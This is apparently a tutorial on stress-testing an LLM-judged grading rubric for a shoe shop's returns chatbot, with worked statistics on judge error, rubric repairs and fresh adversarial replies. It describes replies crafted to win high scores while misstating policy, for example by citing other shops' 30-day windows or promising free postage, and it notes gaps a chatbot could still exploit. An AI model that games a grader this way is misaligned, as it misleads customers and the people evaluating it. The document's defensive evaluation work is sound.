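Here $\hat p$ is the share of replies that score high, $q_1$ is the share of good replies that score high, and $q_0$ is the share of bad replies that score low. $\hat\theta$ estimates the share of replies that are good. Suppose $\hat p$ is 0.82, and in a hand-labelled sample 46 of 50 good replies score high and 40 of 50 bad ones score low. Then $q_1$ is 0.92, $q_0$ is 0.8, and the estimate is (0.82 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.92 − 1), or 86%.

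On these figures, about 28 of the 1,000 ordinary replies are false accepts and about 69 are false rejects. The rubric is therefore more often too harsh than too lenient on ordinary replies, partly because many more of them are good than bad. Testing with the attacks alone would have made it look mainly too lenient.

Lee and colleagues' method gives the corrected estimate a 95% range of about 78% to 99%, mostly because 50 good replies are too few to measure $q_1$ precisely. If the shop only wants to know what share of replies is good, it would do better to hand-grade 100 random replies and ignore the judge, which would give a range of about 79% to 93%. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and all seven made too many mistakes for the correction to beat using the human labels alone.

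### Sorting the faults

The shop now has 17 confirmed exploit answers, 15 from the flagged replies and 2 from the unflagged ones. For each answer, a person marks every criterion again and recalculates the score. If the new score is below 0.8, the judge was at fault; otherwise, the fault lies in the rubric.

| What the reply does | Exploit answers | Score with correct verdicts | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
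| Mentions that many shops allow 30 days, then promises 60 | 4 | 0.6 | Judge |
| Says that worn shoes are fine | 6 | 1.0 | Loose criterion |
| Promises free postage | 3 | 1.0 | Missing criterion |
| Never mentions that the shoes must be unworn | 4 | 0.8 | Weights |

The judge's written reasons help with the first group. In a HealthBench example from Han and Kim, a criterion is met only if the answer asks no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that an answer containing only follow-up questions should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. The shop's criterion about blaming the customer could cause the same confusion, because "met" is the bad outcome. Asking the judge whether blame is "present" or "absent" would avoid it.

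Six of the 50 good but unusual replies scored below 0.8. Four of them started the return for the customer and lost 3 points for not explaining how to start it, which is a rubric error. The other two gave the correct deadline as a date, and the judge failed them for not saying "30 days".

It isn't clear who is wrong about the dates. Model judges can be too strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three with human experts and found the models stricter about whether an answer met a criterion, probably because they treated partly met criteria differently. But the shop's wording could reasonably mean that the reply must give the number. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear wording and a few human labels to decide what it should mean. Here the owner says a date is fine, so she rewrites the criterion.

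### A repair that goes too far

The first repair gives the judge the returns policy and changes the rubric as follows:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States the correct deadline, in days or as a date | +4 |
| Starts the return or explains how to | +3 |
| States that the shoes must be unworn | +3 |
| Has a friendly tone | +1 |
| Blames the customer | −4 |
| States anything that is not in the returns policy | −8 |

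A reply that leaves out "unworn" now scores 8/11, or 0.73, which no longer counts as a high score. A reply that allows worn shoes and promises free postage loses the 3 points for condition and 8 more for the invented promises, so it scores 0.

The shop then regrades the same 50 good but unusual replies. Five of the six that had scored too low now score at least 0.8, but 14 others have dropped below 0.8, so the number scoring too low has risen from 6 to 15. One of the 14 gives the correct deadline, starts the return, mentions that the shoes must be unworn, and adds that the boots also come in a wide fit. The returns policy doesn't mention wide fits, so the reply scores (11 − 8) / 11, or 0.27.

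A shop that tested only attacks would have missed this problem and might have been pleased that so few attacks now succeeded. Like the attack results, the 15 out of 50 isn't an ordinary error rate, because staff chose these replies for being unusual. To see how many errors the repair causes in practice, the shop should also regrade its hand-labelled ordinary replies.

The second repair changes the last criterion to "contradicts the returns policy". Free postage still loses 8 points and the wide fit loses none.

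| | Original | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 32 of 200 (estimated) | 4 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Good but unusual replies scoring below 0.8 | 6 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Damaged replies still scoring 0.8 or more | 9 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The shop should write some new good replies for the final test, because it has adjusted the rubric's wording to suit the 50 it used to compare the versions.

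### Testing with fresh attacks

The attacks need replacing for the same reason. The repairs were designed to catch the original 200, so good results on those prove little. The attacker has to read the repaired rubric and write new replies, preferably to new customer questions. If the shop uses any of these new attacks to repair the rubric again, it needs another set to test that repair.

The stress test should also recheck the checker after a repair. After the first repair, 20 of 100 new attacks scored high, and the checker flagged 9 of those 20. In the earlier check, 75% of flagged replies and 10% of unflagged ones were bad. Reusing those rates would give an estimate of about 8 successful attacks (9 × 0.75 + 11 × 0.1 = 7.85), but a person who read all 20 replies found only 4 bad ones.

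The old rates were misleading because successful attacks had become rarer among the high scorers, so more of the flags were false alarms. What the checker does with a bad reply, or with a good one, may change less. In the first round, it caught an estimated 30 of 32 bad replies and correctly left 18 of 28 good ones unflagged. Lee and colleagues' formula, with "bad" now taking the place of "good", gives

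$$\frac{9/20 + 18/28 - 1}{18/28 + 30/32 - 1} = 0.16$$

or about 3 of the 20, which is much closer. But the formula assumes that the checker spots bad replies as easily as before. If the first repair removed the obvious tricks and left the subtle ones, that assumption fails, and reading the high scorers by hand is safer.

After the second repair, a person reads every high-scoring reply among another 100 fresh attacks and finds none that is bad. This doesn't mean that the true rate is 0. If the attacker succeeded a fraction $p$ of the time, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 attempts would be $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives

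$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3\%$$

So a true rate of nearly 3% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. When no attack succeeds, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 attacks without a success. The attacks also have to be reasonably independent, since 100 rewordings of the same ten tricks provide much less evidence than 100 separate attempts.

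The limit applies only to this attacker. The second repair left a gap, because a chatbot can now say the shop sells a wide fit when it doesn't and lose no points. The attacker concentrated on deadlines, condition and postage, so it never tried this. Another attacker might find the gap on its first attempt, even if this one missed it in 1,000 more attacks.

### Does the repair change which chatbot wins?

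To find out, the shop regrades stored replies from each chatbot with the old and new rubrics. Suppose chatbots A and B each answered the same 100 questions. A leads by 0.86 to 0.84 under the old rubric, but B leads by 0.83 to 0.78 under the new one because A often promises free postage.

B's new lead might be due to chance. The shop should subtract A's score from B's on each question and look at how much the differences vary. If their standard deviation is 0.30, the standard error of the average is 0.30/√100 = 0.03, and the 95% range for B's lead is −0.01 to 0.11. Because that range includes zero, it isn't enough to declare a winner. With the same average and spread on 400 questions, the range would be 0.02 to 0.08, and B's lead would be fairly secure.

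A rubric can make many mistakes and still rank chatbots correctly if it makes them at the same rate for every chatbot. The ranking goes wrong when the mistakes help one chatbot more than another. Suppose 80% of the replies from each of two chatbots, A and B, are good, and the rubric passes 95% of the good replies from both. If it also passes 60% of A's bad replies but only 20% of B's, A's pass rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 88%, and B's is 80%. A leads by 8 points although the two are equally good. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that a judge's raw verdicts could put models in the wrong order, and that estimating and correcting the error rates for each model helped restore the correct order.

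Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch regraded AI research assistants on 65 questions with expert-written rubrics. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Google's assistant clearly beat OpenAI's, by 0.692 to 0.620. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, Google's assistant led by 0.810 to 0.771, a gap that could be due to chance. In the benchmark's original results, judged by an older Claude model, OpenAI's assistant led by 0.703 to 0.693. The shop should repeat its comparison with a second judge before it announces a winner.

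### What to change, and when to stop changing things

The shop should change a criterion if correct verdicts still produce a grade that everyone agrees is wrong. It should change the weights if the rubric already penalizes the problem but too lightly, as with the replies that left out "unworn". If no amount of friendliness or detail should make up for a fault, the rubric needs a veto for that fault.

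If a criterion is clearly worded and the judge still misapplies it, rewriting it is usually the wrong fix. Adding "even if the reply mentions other shops" might have caught the four 60-day replies, but the next attack would use a different number and wording. It is better to give the judge the facts it lacks, have it consider the criterion separately, or use another model. Any of these can change correct verdicts, so the held-back replies need regrading too.

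Some disagreements can't be resolved. The owner and her colleague never agreed on two replies that advise a customer to wear stiff boots around the house for a week before deciding. The owner thinks this advice is kind, while her colleague thinks the customer might then be refused a return. Huynh and colleagues found that model judges matched people's overall scores on instruction-following better when those people agreed with each other, so a poor match on replies like these doesn't necessarily mean the judge is flawed.

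Rao and Callison-Burch recommend sending cases with low agreement to a person. That works for a reply the shop is about to send, because somebody has to decide. In a comparison of chatbots, though, the shop can grade the disputed replies under both readings. If B wins both times, the dispute doesn't affect the result. If B wins only under the owner's reading, the shop should publish both results and say which view of the boots each one assumes.
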